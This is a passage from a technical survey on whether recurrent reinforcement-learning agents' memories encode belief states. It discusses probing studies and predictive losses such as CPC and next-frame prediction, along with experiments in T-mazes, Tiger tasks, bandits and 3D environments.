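When Lambrechts and colleagues tested the GRU on histories from increasingly random policies, the mutual information rose during training at all six levels of randomness, from none to fully random, but was lower for more random policies. They offer two reasons why it carries over this well to other policies. A value function generally needs more information about the history than an optimal policy does, and the agent had already seen varied histories while exploring.

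The fully random policy is the study's closest equivalent to an untrained baseline, because the histories it generates don't depend on the network's weights. Lambrechts and colleagues do not report the control that Hennig and colleagues used for their value networks, a separately fitted probe on a network with random weights. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of a final estimate such as 4.5 bits comes from training. The conditioning experiments suggest that much of it could be present without training, since random networks there reached about three fifths of the trained score. This is less of a worry for the T-Maze, because a random network with a short memory would lose the information from the sign long before the junction.

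The estimator may also inflate the estimates somewhat. As Lambrechts and colleagues describe the procedure, they score the MINE network on the same 10,000 pairs used to train it. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone, so it could memorise some of the pairs. In the deterministic T-Maze the effect is probably small, because an optimal agent has only 102 different beliefs and the estimates stayed below the known limit. In the hikes, nearly every set of particles is different, so if the network memorised every pair, the estimate could reach log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits even if memory and belief were unrelated. The estimates in the Varying Mountain Hike are far lower, but scoring on fresh episodes would show whether memorised pairs account for part of them.

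### Inferring a belief from behaviour

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a family of tasks so that it can adapt quickly to any one of them. It keeps its memory from one episode to the next but isn't told which task it faces, so the task is a part of the environment state that it has to infer.

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that these agents' memory acts as a belief about the task. They test this without a probe, by training a second agent whose memory they reset after every episode. From the second episode on, each of this agent's observations includes the task's identity. If the two agents behave alike, Alver and Precup conclude that the first agent's memory carries a belief about the task between episodes.

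They use two small environments. One is a ten-pull bandit in which one lever always pays 1 and the other never pays. The other is a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end, where the agent spends two episodes. Both agents use an LSTM with 48 units, and the results are averages over 20 training runs. In the bandit, both agents earned 9.5 on average, the best possible score, because the first pull is a guess worth 0.5 on average and the other nine are always right. In the corridor, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

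The experiment shows that the ordinary agent's memory carries enough information for it to act like an agent that has been told the task, but it does not decode a posterior or a state. In both environments, the first episode reveals the task completely, so the belief afterwards puts probability 1 on one task. An agent that stored "left lever" as a plain label would therefore do as well as one that stored a probability.

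The test would also fail on tasks where a belief matters more. Suppose the levers paid out 80% and 20% of the time. After one pull, even an agent with a perfect belief would identify the better lever with a probability of only 0.8. On the second pull, it would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while an agent that knew the task would earn 0.8. The two agents would behave differently even though the first was doing the right thing. The proper comparison is with an agent that receives the exact belief rather than the true task. Mikulik and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison by running trained networks alongside a Bayes-optimal agent.

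Alver and Precup also use their hypothesis to explain several failures that other researchers had reported. For instance, these agents do poorly when rewards are sparse, which Alver and Precup explain by noting that reward is the agent's evidence about which task it is in. The agents also do poorly on tasks outside the training family, such as walking backwards after learning only to walk forwards, because training never taught the network to recognise such tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but they would apply equally well to an agent that stores the task as a label.

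The 2025 workshop paper *Echo of Bayes* decodes a posterior from the memory states of recurrent networks that learned what to remember without a model of the environment. The networks were trained in two environments where the experimenter knows the true state and the agent does not. According to the abstract, the decoded belief distributions closely match the true ones in both. This is a more direct result than mutual information because it yields the probabilities themselves. But the abstract includes no error figure and no comparison with an untrained network. It also attributes the memories to algorithms that help agents learn useful memory functions, so the training signal may have included more than the ordinary reward loss.

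### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

Larger environments usually don't allow an exact reference belief, but a well-designed probe can still show what an agent trained on reward alone stores in memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM agent to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agent can't see. At each step it receives only the goal's location and its own position and heading, so it has to find walls by bumping into them. It is trained only on a reward for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and its network has no map-like component.

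The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never been in, and its paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest route. A simple rule that walks towards the goal and follows walls always reached the goal, but its paths were only 46% as efficient, even though an oracle chose whether to follow each wall to the left or right.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agent's memory reached by rebuilding its memory state at each step from only the latest k observations. The agent almost never succeeded with k = 1, and its performance kept improving until k reached about a thousand steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average.

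They then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen memory. One predicted with 98% accuracy on held-out data whether the last action had caused a collision. The agent has no collision sensor, so it can only infer a collision from moving less than a forward step should have taken it. Ten of the 3,072 memory coordinates were enough for 96% accuracy. Other probes decoded a floor plan showing which areas were walkable.

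These probes recover parts of the state, not a posterior. This makes little difference for collisions, because the agent's movement almost always reveals whether it collided. It matters more for the floor plan, because the agent has never been near some areas, and the right belief about those is a probability between 0 and 1. Computing that probability would require a distribution over the floor plans of houses, which nobody has in an exact form. A decoded map can therefore show that the memory contains spatial information without showing that it represents uncertainty about the right places.

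Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether an agent uses what is in its memory, which a probe score alone can't establish. They let one agent walk from a start to a target, then copied its final memory into a second agent that had to make the same trip or the return trip. The second agent did far better on both trips than it would have without the copied memory, and it took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours. Its own observations contain nothing about walls, so the improvement must have come from the memory.

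The shortcuts also suggest that the memory is selective. According to Wijmans and colleagues, it keeps the features of the house that matter for reaching the goal but not excursions and detours. Information about irrelevant variables similarly fell in the T-Maze, but those variables had been added to the task, whereas the irrelevant details here were already part of it.

### Studies from 2026

Newer studies also probe recurrent agents for the true state. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), pairs of GRU agents exchange messages. Each agent sees its own state, one of three possible values, only at the first step. A linear probe on the memory recovered the agent's own state with perfect accuracy at all ten steps in all ten runs. Accuracy for the partner's state rose from chance (0.334) at the first step to 0.999 after two rounds of messages.

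The correct belief about the partner starts at one third for each value and ends close to certainty, and the probe's accuracy matches it at both ends. The study doesn't measure a belief in between. A perfect score for the agent's own state may not require training the agent. A random GRU that keeps about 65% of its activity per step, roughly what the default weights gave in the conditioning experiments, would still retain 2% of the first input's trace after nine steps. With no noise added to the memory, a linear probe might well be able to read that.

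Success rates can show when reward makes memory useful to an agent, but not whether that memory holds a belief. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares success rates across several recurrent designs and reward schemes. In one of its environments, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later turn in the matching direction at a junction.

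With a view of only 3 × 3 cells, an agent doesn't see the object unless it looks for it. GRU and LSTM agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded 49% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a reward bonus for unfamiliar observations, success rates rose by 42 percentage points for the GRU and 48 for the LSTM. The networks could remember the cue, but the task reward alone rarely led the agents to use it.

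In another of their environments, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. RetNet, a newer recurrent design, succeeded 16% of the time when the only reward was for reaching the end. A reward for each step forward along the path raised this to 75%, while rewards that were about as frequent but given for re-entering familiar cells lowered it to 7%. A recurrent design's success in a given environment can therefore depend heavily on which events are rewarded. An experimenter who probes such an agent and finds no belief should check whether the reward ever depended on having one.

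*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) offers a better way to score probes for the true state. It uses tasks with a hidden automaton, a small machine that moves between states according to fixed rules, and fits a linear classifier to predict the automaton's state from a policy's features. Its score, called recovery, is

(accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than this guess, and 1 means that it is always right. If, for example, a blind agent collided on 20% of its steps, always answering "no collision" would be right 80% of the time, and a probe with 98% accuracy would have a recovery of 0.9.

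Decoding can also be easier if the agent stays in a few of the automaton's states, so the study also probes histories from uniformly random play, for the same reason that the GRU experiment uses random policies. To test whether the policy uses the decoded state, the study shifts the policy's activity along the direction that the probe associates with a different state, and checks whether the preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict. The baseline is a shift of the same size in a random direction. In the T-Maze, this would mean changing the memory from "up" to "down" halfway along the corridor and checking whether the agent then turns down at the junction. The method still targets a single state, so applying it to a belief of 0.85 would require a direction that corresponds to a degree of confidence.

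An agent trained on reward alone may also encode something that neither a state probe nor a belief probe tests for. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that the agent's memory is a statistic of the belief, containing only the part that the optimal action depends on. It connects this part to the co-state from control theory, which measures how much the total future cost would change if a state variable were slightly different. When an agent has to balance a pole, for example, the co-state of the pole's angle would be the extra future cost of the pole leaning one degree further.

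The study numerically computed the optimal co-states for a stabilisation task and looked for them in the memory. A co-state depends on the state, so a memory that tracks the state will partly predict the co-state too. The study therefore counted only information about the co-state beyond what the state explains. With training on reward alone, most memory states had none. When training included an objective that targets the co-state directly, nearly all of them had some. The study doesn't decode a posterior, but its result counts against the idea that reward alone produces the most useful summary of the belief. It also shows that an additional training objective can put into memory a specific quantity that reward mostly leaves out.

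## What a predictive loss puts into memory

A predictive loss gives the network much more feedback than reward does, because observations arrive at every step, while many tasks give a reward only at the end of an episode. Whether this feedback produces a belief depends on what the network has to predict, how far ahead, and from what data.

### Why forecasting requires a belief

*Bridging State and History Representations* lists three conditions under which a memory counts as a belief. The network must compute each new memory state using only the old one, the last action and the new observation. The memory state and the next action must determine the expected reward, and they must also determine the probability of each next observation. A recurrent network meets the first condition by design, and a predictive loss is meant to achieve the other two.

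Suppose the forecasts are exactly right, and two histories lead to the same memory state. The forecast depends only on the memory state and the action, so the next observation has the same probabilities after both histories. If the agent then takes the same action and sees the same observation, the update produces the same new memory state for both. The probabilities therefore also agree at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later one. Every future sequence of observations has the same probability after both histories, whatever the agent does, which means the histories have the same predictive belief. If predictions determine the belief over environment states, as in the Tiger task, the memory state determines that belief too.

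This argument relies on the recurrent update. In the five-state line described earlier, the correct one-step forecasts are the same after one float as after two, so a network that gave both histories the same memory state would make no error at that step. After one more float, the correct forecasts differ, but the network would still give the same forecast for both. Training sends this error back through the update until the two histories lead to different memory states.

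In the Tiger task, a predictive loss gives only a weak immediate incentive to separate beliefs that call for different actions. When the agent has heard one more growl from the left than from the right, the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745. When it has heard two more, the probability is 0.829. Forecasting 0.787 in both cases would add only about 0.008 bits to the loss per forecast, even though the agent should listen again in the first case and open a door in the second. If the next growl comes from the right, however, the correct forecasts become 0.5 and 0.745, and using one forecast for both adds about 0.05 bits. Most of the incentive to separate the two beliefs therefore comes from later steps.

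The argument shows only that the memory state determines the belief, not that a small probe can read it. A network that stored every observation in order would meet all three conditions, even if a small probe couldn't compute the belief from that record. The argument also assumes that the network forecasts correctly after every history and for every action, which it won't do if it was trained on a limited set of behaviour.

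Reward alone gives a weaker guarantee than a predictive loss. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves that a capable agent's memory must keep the information about its environment that affects its decisions, but the environment's full dynamics may not be decodable from that memory. To guarantee that they are, the proof adds auxiliary goals whose values amount to one-step forecasts.

### Where the argument stops

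Training a network to forecast observations does not make it remember a variable that no later observation depends on. In the deterministic T-Maze, an agent that always walks right sees the sign once, and its turn at the junction ends the episode, so no later observation depends on what the sign showed. The network does need its position to forecast when the junction will appear. If it couldn't count steps, it would have to give the junction a probability of 1/49 in every corridor cell, which would add about 7 bits to the loss per episode. Trained on forecasts alone, the memory would hold the position but not the sign, and the agent would have to guess at the junction.

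Two changes can fix this in the T-Maze. The network can also predict rewards, since the reward for a turn depends on the layout, or the data can include agents that sometimes walk back to the start, where the sign is visible again. Only reward prediction would help in Baisero and Amato's corridor, where the agent carries a load it can't observe, because the load affects rewards but never observations.

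*When Does Reward Teach State?* tests this limit. In one task, the hidden state is the remainder when the binary number written so far is divided by 5. The agent sees every digit, so it could compute the state, but the digits that the environment draws don't depend on the state. The study added a channel that shows one extra symbol per step, which identifies the state with probability β and is otherwise random. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict this symbol.

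At β = 0, the predictive loss had only noise to forecast. A linear probe still did better than always guessing the most frequent state, by a margin of 0.14, which the study attributes to reward alone. At β = 0.10, the margin rose to 0.47. Agents that saw the channel but didn't have the loss reached 0.38, so most of the rise came from seeing the channel, and the loss added about 0.09. The history always determines the state in this task, so the experiment covers memory but not degrees of confidence.

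*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* describes another problem with one-step forecasts. In principle they are enough, because the probability of a long sequence is a product of one-step probabilities. But in a realistic 3D environment the next frame looks almost the same as the last few, so a network can forecast it well without older memories, and the gradient that would teach it to keep those memories is close to zero. If an agent returns to a room after 200 steps, only the few forecasts around its return give feedback on how well it remembered the room. A forecast 30 steps ahead depends more on the layout of the building, because the recent frames no longer show what the agent will see.

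### Next-frame prediction

Guo and colleagues compared three losses on the same kind of network. A convolutional network turns each 84 × 84 pixel image into a vector of 512 numbers. A GRU with 512 units combines this vector with the last action to produce the memory state.

For next-frame prediction, a second convolutional network, run in reverse, generates the next image from the memory state and the chosen action. The loss compares each pixel's forecast, a number between 0 and 1, with its true value, so when several next images are possible, the best forecast is a blurred average of them.

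A blurred forecast can still carry information about the agent's belief. If the agent believes there is a red wall round the corner with probability 0.85, and otherwise a blue one, the best forecast under this loss is a mixture that is 85% red. This average weights the image for each possible state by that state's probability, so it loses information about the belief only if different beliefs lead to the same average. This may be why Guo and colleagues found uncertainty in networks trained with this loss, even though the forecasts can't represent a distribution over images.

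### Contrastive predictive coding

Generating an image takes a lot of capacity, and most of the detail has no bearing on the state. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, trains the network to recognise the future observation instead of generating it:

1. Encode every observation as a vector, and let a recurrent network summarise the vectors up to the present step in its memory state.
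2. Take the true observation from k steps later, and mix it with observations drawn at random from the data.
3. Give each candidate a score for how well it fits the memory state.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true observation.

Guo and colleagues use one random observation for each true one. Their classifier outputs the probability that an observation is the true one, so the loss for each pair is

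−ln σ(f(o⁺, h)) − ln(1 − σ(f(o⁻, h))),

where o⁺ is the true observation, o⁻ the random one, h the memory state, f the score, and σ the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is lowest when

f(o, h) = ln(p(o | h) / p(o)),

the log of how much more likely the observation is given the memory state than in the data as a whole.

In the Tiger task, suppose that half of all growls come from the left and that the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. The classifier's best score is ln(0.745/0.5) = 0.40 for a left growl and ln(0.255/0.5) = −0.67 for a right growl. The denominator, p(o) = 0.5, is the same for every memory state, so the classifier can reach these scores only if the memory state contains the probability of a left growl, 0.745, which determines the belief.

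Van den Oord and colleagues also show that, with N candidates, log N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the memory state and the future observation. This bound cannot exceed log N, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information. The paper's corrected version of the loss estimates mutual information more accurately, but the representations learned with it were no more useful in later tasks. Experimenters should therefore measure what the memory holds with a separate probe rather than rely on the training loss.

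The prediction distance k strongly affects what can be decoded from a network. Van den Oord and colleagues trained networks on recorded speech, then used a linear classifier to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. The classifier's accuracy was 28.5% when the network had learned to predict two 10-millisecond steps ahead, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network. Accuracy rose to 57.6% with four steps and 64.6% with twelve, then fell slightly to 63.8% with sixteen.

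### Adding the future actions

An agent's observation 30 steps ahead depends on the actions it takes in between. CPC isn't given those actions, so its best score averages over everything the agent might do.

Suppose the Tiger agent has a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, takes one of the three actions at random, and then listens. If the random action was to listen, the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745. If the agent opened a door, the task reset and the probability is 0.5. A forecast made without knowing the action gives the average, 0.58. Each further unknown action brings the forecast closer to 0.5, so it quickly becomes less informative about the present belief.

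CPC|Action, which Guo and colleagues introduced, gives the network the actions:

1. The first GRU reads the history and produces the memory state.
2. For each time step, choose a distance at random between 1 and a maximum, for example 30.
3. Start a second GRU from the memory state, and feed it only the actions that the agent took over that distance. It receives no observations.
4. Give its output to the classifier together with the true observation at that distance, and again with a random one.
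5. Average the losses and adjust all the networks, including the first GRU.

The second GRU's only information about the past is the memory state it starts from, so errors in forecasts many steps ahead directly train the present memory. Like the predictive belief, these forecasts are conditional on future actions. For comparison, Guo and colleagues ran plain CPC on the same architecture, giving the second GRU a constant vector instead of the actions.

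### Training on random behaviour, without a control task

Guo and colleagues collected their data with a policy that picked a random action and repeated it one to five times. They never trained the networks on rewards or used them to control an agent. The study therefore tests what forecasting can put into memory without possible interference from a reward loss, but it can't show whether an agent would use that information.

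The four main environments came from DeepMind Lab, a platform for first-person 3D simulations. They were a room with objects in fixed places, a room with objects in random places, a fixed maze with objects in random places, and a hilly terrain with a finite set of maps. The networks trained for 200,000 updates, each on 64 segments of 100 steps, and every result is an average of only two training runs.

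The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units. They predicted the agent's current and past positions and headings, and the locations of objects. In these four environments they also received the agent's starting position and heading. No gradient passed from the probes into the memory, and the scores come from episodes not used for training.

In the two rooms, position and heading together have 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 possible values, so a uniform guess has a log loss of 5.9. The table gives the probes' losses for current position and heading.

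| Training loss | Fixed room | Random room | Maze | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | 0.118 | 0.517 | 0.178 | 1.831 |
| CPC, 1 step ahead | 0.579 | 2.010 | 0.622 | 3.393 |
| CPC, up to 30 steps | 0.562 | 0.482 | 0.244 | 2.280 |
| CPC with actions, 1 step | 0.689 | 2.274 | 0.638 | 3.348 |
| CPC with actions, up to 30 steps | 0.240 | 0.689 | 0.182 | 1.589 |

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.118 means the probe gave the true position and heading a typical probability of 0.89. A loss of 1.589, the best in the terrain, corresponds to a probability of 0.20, and a loss of 3.393 corresponds to 0.03.

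Predicting up to 30 steps ahead instead of one reduced the loss in every environment, usually by half or more, but for plain CPC in the fixed room the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The actions made no consistent difference when predicting one step ahead, but helped in three of the four environments when predicting up to 30. This fits the idea that unknown actions add more uncertainty to distant predictions than to near ones. But in the terrain, plain CPC varied so much between the two runs that the advantage of the actions is uncertain.

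Next-frame prediction did much better than one-step CPC in every environment. A network has to get every part of an image right to generate it, but may need only one obvious feature to tell it apart from a random image. Position was therefore easy to decode from memory trained with a one-step loss in visually simple environments, despite the weak signal that Gregor and colleagues describe. CPC|Action had the lowest loss in the terrain, but its lead over next-frame prediction was within the variation between runs.

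Both CPC losses with up to 30 steps did slightly better on past positions than next-frame prediction in all four environments. In the terrain, for example, the losses on past positions were 0.340 for plain CPC, 0.344 for CPC with actions and 0.405 for next-frame prediction. Forecasting the next image rarely requires knowing the agent's route so far.

Every row has the same architecture and probe, so the differences between losses are informative. But the scores don't show how much of the position came from memory, because the comparison includes neither an untrained network nor a probe that sees only the current image. In a fixed room, a single first-person image may reveal most of the position.

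### Objects the networks did not remember

The probe for objects had nearly the same loss for all five versions in the random room (0.481 to 0.498) and in the maze (0.322 to 0.330). Guo and colleagues conclude that the memory contained no information about where the objects were. The losses were low in the fixed room (0.040 to 0.049), but the objects there are always in the same places, so the probe probably memorised them. In the terrain, the memory probably encoded which of the finite set of maps the agent was on, and the probe could then supply the objects' locations on that map.

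Guo and colleagues suspected that remembering the objects did little to improve forecasts, because the objects took up too little of each image and had too little effect on later ones. They tested this with two versions of a small room containing two randomly placed objects. In one version the objects did nothing, while in the other, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting position, which changed the whole view.

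| Training loss | Objects do nothing | Objects teleport the agent | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 | 27% |
| CPC, up to 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 | 18% |
| CPC with actions, up to 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 | 48% |

When the objects did nothing, the decoded location disappeared as soon as the agent turned away. When the objects teleported the agent, the location remained decodable after the agent had moved elsewhere. After the agent had seen one object, the probe also ruled out places where the agent had looked for the other and not found it, so the memory held negative evidence too.

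Teleporting also changes where a random agent goes and what it sees, so some of the improvement may come from the data rather than the loss. Still, the result agrees with the theory that forecasting keeps a variable in memory to the extent that the variable affects future observations. An agent has no use for information about an irrelevant object, but neither loss distinguishes such an object from one that yields a reward without changing the view.

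### Whether the memory held uncertainty

The clearest example comes from a simulated square room made of grid cells. The agent moves and turns at random and sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, so every view from the middle of the room looks the same. Guo and colleagues used CPC|Action to train a network to make forecasts up to 30 steps ahead, then fitted a classifier to decode position and heading.

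At first the decoded probabilities were spread over much of the room. During the first 30 steps they narrowed only as the agent's movements ruled out some positions. For instance, an agent that has walked five cells forward without seeing a wall can't have started right in front of one. At step 32 the agent saw the top wall, and the probabilities immediately narrowed to three neighbouring states. After about 20 more steps they settled on one state and stayed there.

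The decoded distribution changes as a correct belief would, but the evidence is images from one episode. Bayes' rule gives the exact belief at every step in a grid room with known rules, but the study doesn't report a comparison with it. The images show that the uncertainty shrank at the right time, but not whether the decoded probabilities were correct.

The 3D test used two parallel hallways. The agent started in one at random and could only find out which when it got near the exit. The probe didn't receive the starting position. With all three losses, the decoded position was ambiguous between the two hallways at first and became certain once the agent could see out. This test covers only even odds and certainty, which are the easiest cases. Testing for a belief of 0.85, which decides whether the Tiger agent should keep listening, would need evidence that arrives gradually and is sometimes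 wrong.

The random room is also ambiguous, because it is nearly symmetric and only faint moving lights on the walls distinguish its sides. If the agent's history left two mirror-image positions equally likely, even the exact belief would have an expected loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Part of CPC|Action's loss of 0.689 could therefore be uncertainty that the memory represents correctly. But plain CPC reached 0.482, which suggests that the lights did contain usable information. Without a reference belief, a probe's loss can't separate correctly represented uncertainty from information missing from the memory.

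### Generating possible futures

Gregor and colleagues combined the second recurrent network with a generative model that can represent many possible images, not just their average. Their model, SimCore, starts a simulation network from the memory state and feeds it the agent's actions. After some number of steps, the simulated state conditions the generative model, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the image the agent saw at that point. To limit computation, they simulated from about six random points per training sequence and computed the loss on about two future images for each. The maximum number of simulated steps, called the overshoot length, was typically between 4 and 32.

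A powerful generative model may learn to produce plausible images in general without using the memory state. The loss then no longer depends on the memory, and the gradient that should shape the memory vanishes. Gregor and colleagues encountered this problem with several standard models before settling on a modified design that avoided it.

They compared the generative loss with a deterministic forecast and with CPC|Action in a simulated city of randomly placed coloured buildings. A scripted policy moved the agent between random locations, again without reinforcement learning. Probes decoded the agent's position and a top-down map of the city.

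Longer overshoot improved the position and map scores for every loss, up to a point. The contrastive loss gave the best position scores at every overshoot length but poor map scores. The generative loss gave the best map scores and gained the most from longer overshoot. In the paper's examples, the squared error of the decoded map was about 160 for the contrastive loss with an overshoot length of 1, and about 117 for the generative loss with an overshoot length of 12 and an added memory module.

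Gregor and colleagues suggest that knowing its position accurately helps the network tell one moment of an episode from another, but that it doesn't need a map to tell one city from another. What the memory holds therefore depends on which alternatives the network has to rule out. An experimenter who wants a contrastive loss to produce a map might try drawing the alternatives at random from observations of the same city, since only a map would help rule those out.

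A memory module that merged new information into what it already held also gave better maps than one that stored every past vector separately. The second module probably contained the information, but in a form that the decoder couldn't easily extract. The two-way mapping test would detect this difference between storing a history and storing a belief.

When agents were trained with both the same loss and reinforcement learning, the decoded maps became less stable, and the map probe's error varied widely during training. Gregor and colleagues list possible reasons: the reward gradients may change the memory, the policy keeps changing, and the network may change how it encodes the map faster than the probe can follow. Fitting a new probe to a frozen copy of the network would test the last explanation.

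### Training on the true state

If the simulator can log the true state, the network can be trained to predict it directly. In the 2018 workshop paper *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues trained agents with an added model p(s | h) of the environment state s given the memory state h. The agents receive the true state only as a training target, never as an input, so they don't need it after training. As shown earlier for the state classifier, the average log loss on true states is lowest when the output equals the belief, so this loss trains the model to output the belief.

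A successful probe of such an agent therefore shows only that training reached its target and that the network can represent the belief. It does not show that the belief arises from learning to act or to predict observations. The result can still serve as a reference for other agents. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, an agent trained on reward alone in a counting task with 11 remainders reached only about 31% of the probe margin that true-state training achieved.

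One of Moreno and colleagues' two tasks is a version of Pac-Man on a 15 × 19 grid where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. They trained a new generative model on each agent's memory states to reconstruct the full grid, and scored it on separate episodes. Reconstructions were best for the agent trained on true states, second best for one trained to reconstruct its observations, and worst for the agent trained only on reward. Samples decoded from the memory of the agent trained on true states tracked the ghosts and the food it had already eaten.

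In the second task, a rolling robot has to step on numbered tiles in an order it only partly knows. The belief output was four separate distributions, one for each place in the sequence. But each tile is next to the previous one, so knowing one digit changes the probabilities of the next. Four separate distributions can't express this dependence, so even perfect training would give the correct belief about each digit but not about the whole sequence.

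Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, use the true state more selectively. They first learn a compact description of the parts of the state that the agent can't see and that affect its task. They then train a generative model to sample this description given the history, and the policy acts on the samples and the current observation. In one test task, the agent can open one of three boxes, only one of which holds a reward of 1, or first give up 0.2 of reward to have a sphinx reveal the right one. The description only has to encode which box is right. In a variant with random colours flashing in the background, it should leave the colours out, so a probe for the complete state would score poorly on them by design.

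### What later losses have changed

Later losses often train the network to predict its own vectors instead of observations. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020) trains the memory to predict an encoded version of future observations, and trains the encoding to predict the memory. The network doesn't have to generate images, so the observations can also include text or rewards.

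Forecasting one's own vectors has a trivial solution, because a network that always outputs the same vector predicts it perfectly. *Bridging State and History Representations* explains why a common remedy, in which the target vector counts as fixed during each update, can avoid this collapse. It also shows that a separate reward forecast is unnecessary if the agent's value estimates Q are exact. The expected reward is then

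r(h, a) = Q(h, a) − γ E[max Q(h′, a′)],

where h′ is the next memory state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The next-state forecast gives the distribution of h′, so the memory already contains everything needed to work out the reward.

But these losses guarantee less about belief. The same paper proves that a recurrent memory that predicts observations and rewards also predicts its own next state, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose again that the Tiger agent sometimes glimpses a clock that never affects a payoff. To predict observations, its memory must track the time. A memory that holds only the lead in growls can still predict its own next state and the reward exactly.

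Predicting vectors is also current practice in multitask agents. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its encoder to support predictions of the next vector, the reward and the end of the episode, but does not use these predictions to plan. If a probe for the full belief fails on an agent trained this way, the agent's memory may still hold the variables that affect reward, so the experimenter should score those variables separately.

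The probing procedure has also become more standard. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* provides 30,000 episodes for each of two maze sizes, recorded with a scripted policy so that the data don't favour any one type of agent. The benchmark fixes the probe at four hidden layers of 1,024 units, because a linear probe could not extract the wall layout. It scores only the second half of each episode, by which time a perfect memory could contain the whole maze. This prevents places the agent has not yet seen from lowering the score, but it also leaves out the steps at which a belief about the maze would be uncertain.

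## Comparing agents with and without a predictive loss

Guo and colleagues' networks did not choose actions, so their results can't show whether a predictive loss helps an agent. Testing this requires training the same agent with and without the loss, then comparing both the returns and the memories. Kuo and colleagues come closest to this, because they chose tasks for which they could compute both the belief and the optimal policy.

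### Two agents with the same layers

Both agents feed the latest observation, the latest reward and the previous action into a recurrent layer of 256 units. A narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task, then summarises the memory state. A hidden layer of 32 units takes this summary as input, and its output determines the agent's action and value estimate. The agents differ in what trains the recurrent layer and the narrow layer.

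In the reward-only agent, which follows a standard design called RL², the reinforcement-learning loss trains every layer. In the predictive agent, the narrow layer contains the means and variances of a normal distribution over a short vector m. Two small decoder networks take a sample of m and the agent's action, then forecast the next observation and the next reward. At each step, training reduces

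−ln p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − ln p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + 0.01 · KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁),

where qₜ is the distribution in the narrow layer at step t. The first two terms are the forecast errors, and the last is a regularisation term that penalises changes in the distribution. The reinforcement-learning loss trains only the policy network that reads the narrow layer, and its gradient doesn't reach the layers below.

The regularisation term encourages the network to store a belief rather than a record of the history. Moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5, which adds 0.005 to the loss. In a Tiger task where growls are right 80% of the time, remembering the first growl lets the network forecast the next one with probability 0.68 instead of 0.5. This lowers the average forecast error by 0.066, which outweighs the penalty. Storing the first growl again in a separate coordinate, to keep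 track of the order, would add the same penalty without improving any forecast. The term also penalises forgetting, because going back to an earlier distribution is a change too. It therefore discourages new details more than it removes old ones.

### Six kinds of task

| Task | What the agent has to infer | Steps per episode | Size of the narrow layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | each lever's payout rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 | 40 | 8 |
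| Dynamic bandit | which of two payout rates each lever has now | 300 | 8 |
| Tiger | the tiger's door, from growls that are right 80% or 70% of the time | 20–30 | 4 |
| Dynamic Tiger | the same, when the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 per step | 30–40 | 4 |
| Oracle bandit | which of ten levers pays 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Latent goal cart | whether the goal is at +1 or −1 | 30 | 8 |

The dynamic bandit has three versions. In the symmetric one, both levers switch between payout rates of 0.1 and 0.9 with probability 0.1 per step. In another, the second lever's rates are 0.4 and 0.6, so pulling it gives less evidence. In the last, the second lever switches with probability 0.5, so its past payouts give no information about its present rate.

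In the oracle bandit, the eleventh lever, called the oracle, gives a reward of a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that lever 3 gives 5. The best policy pulls the oracle lever once and the winning lever five times, for an average total of 25.55 before discounting. An agent that ignores the oracle and tries the ten levers one by one until it finds the winner gets 14.4. An agent that pulls the oracle first but then searches the same way gets 11.55, because it uses a pull to get information that it then ignores.

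### Where both agents earned near-optimal returns

Both agents approached the optimal return on the bandits, the stationary Tiger tasks, the easier dynamic Tiger and the cart. Kuo and colleagues then applied the two-way mapping test, which fits one map from memory to belief and another from belief to memory. They ran it separately on the narrow and recurrent layers, with at least five training runs per agent. The table gives the average state errors for the narrow layer, in hundredths.

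| Task | Layer to belief, reward-only | Layer to belief, predictive | Belief to layer, reward-only | Belief to layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
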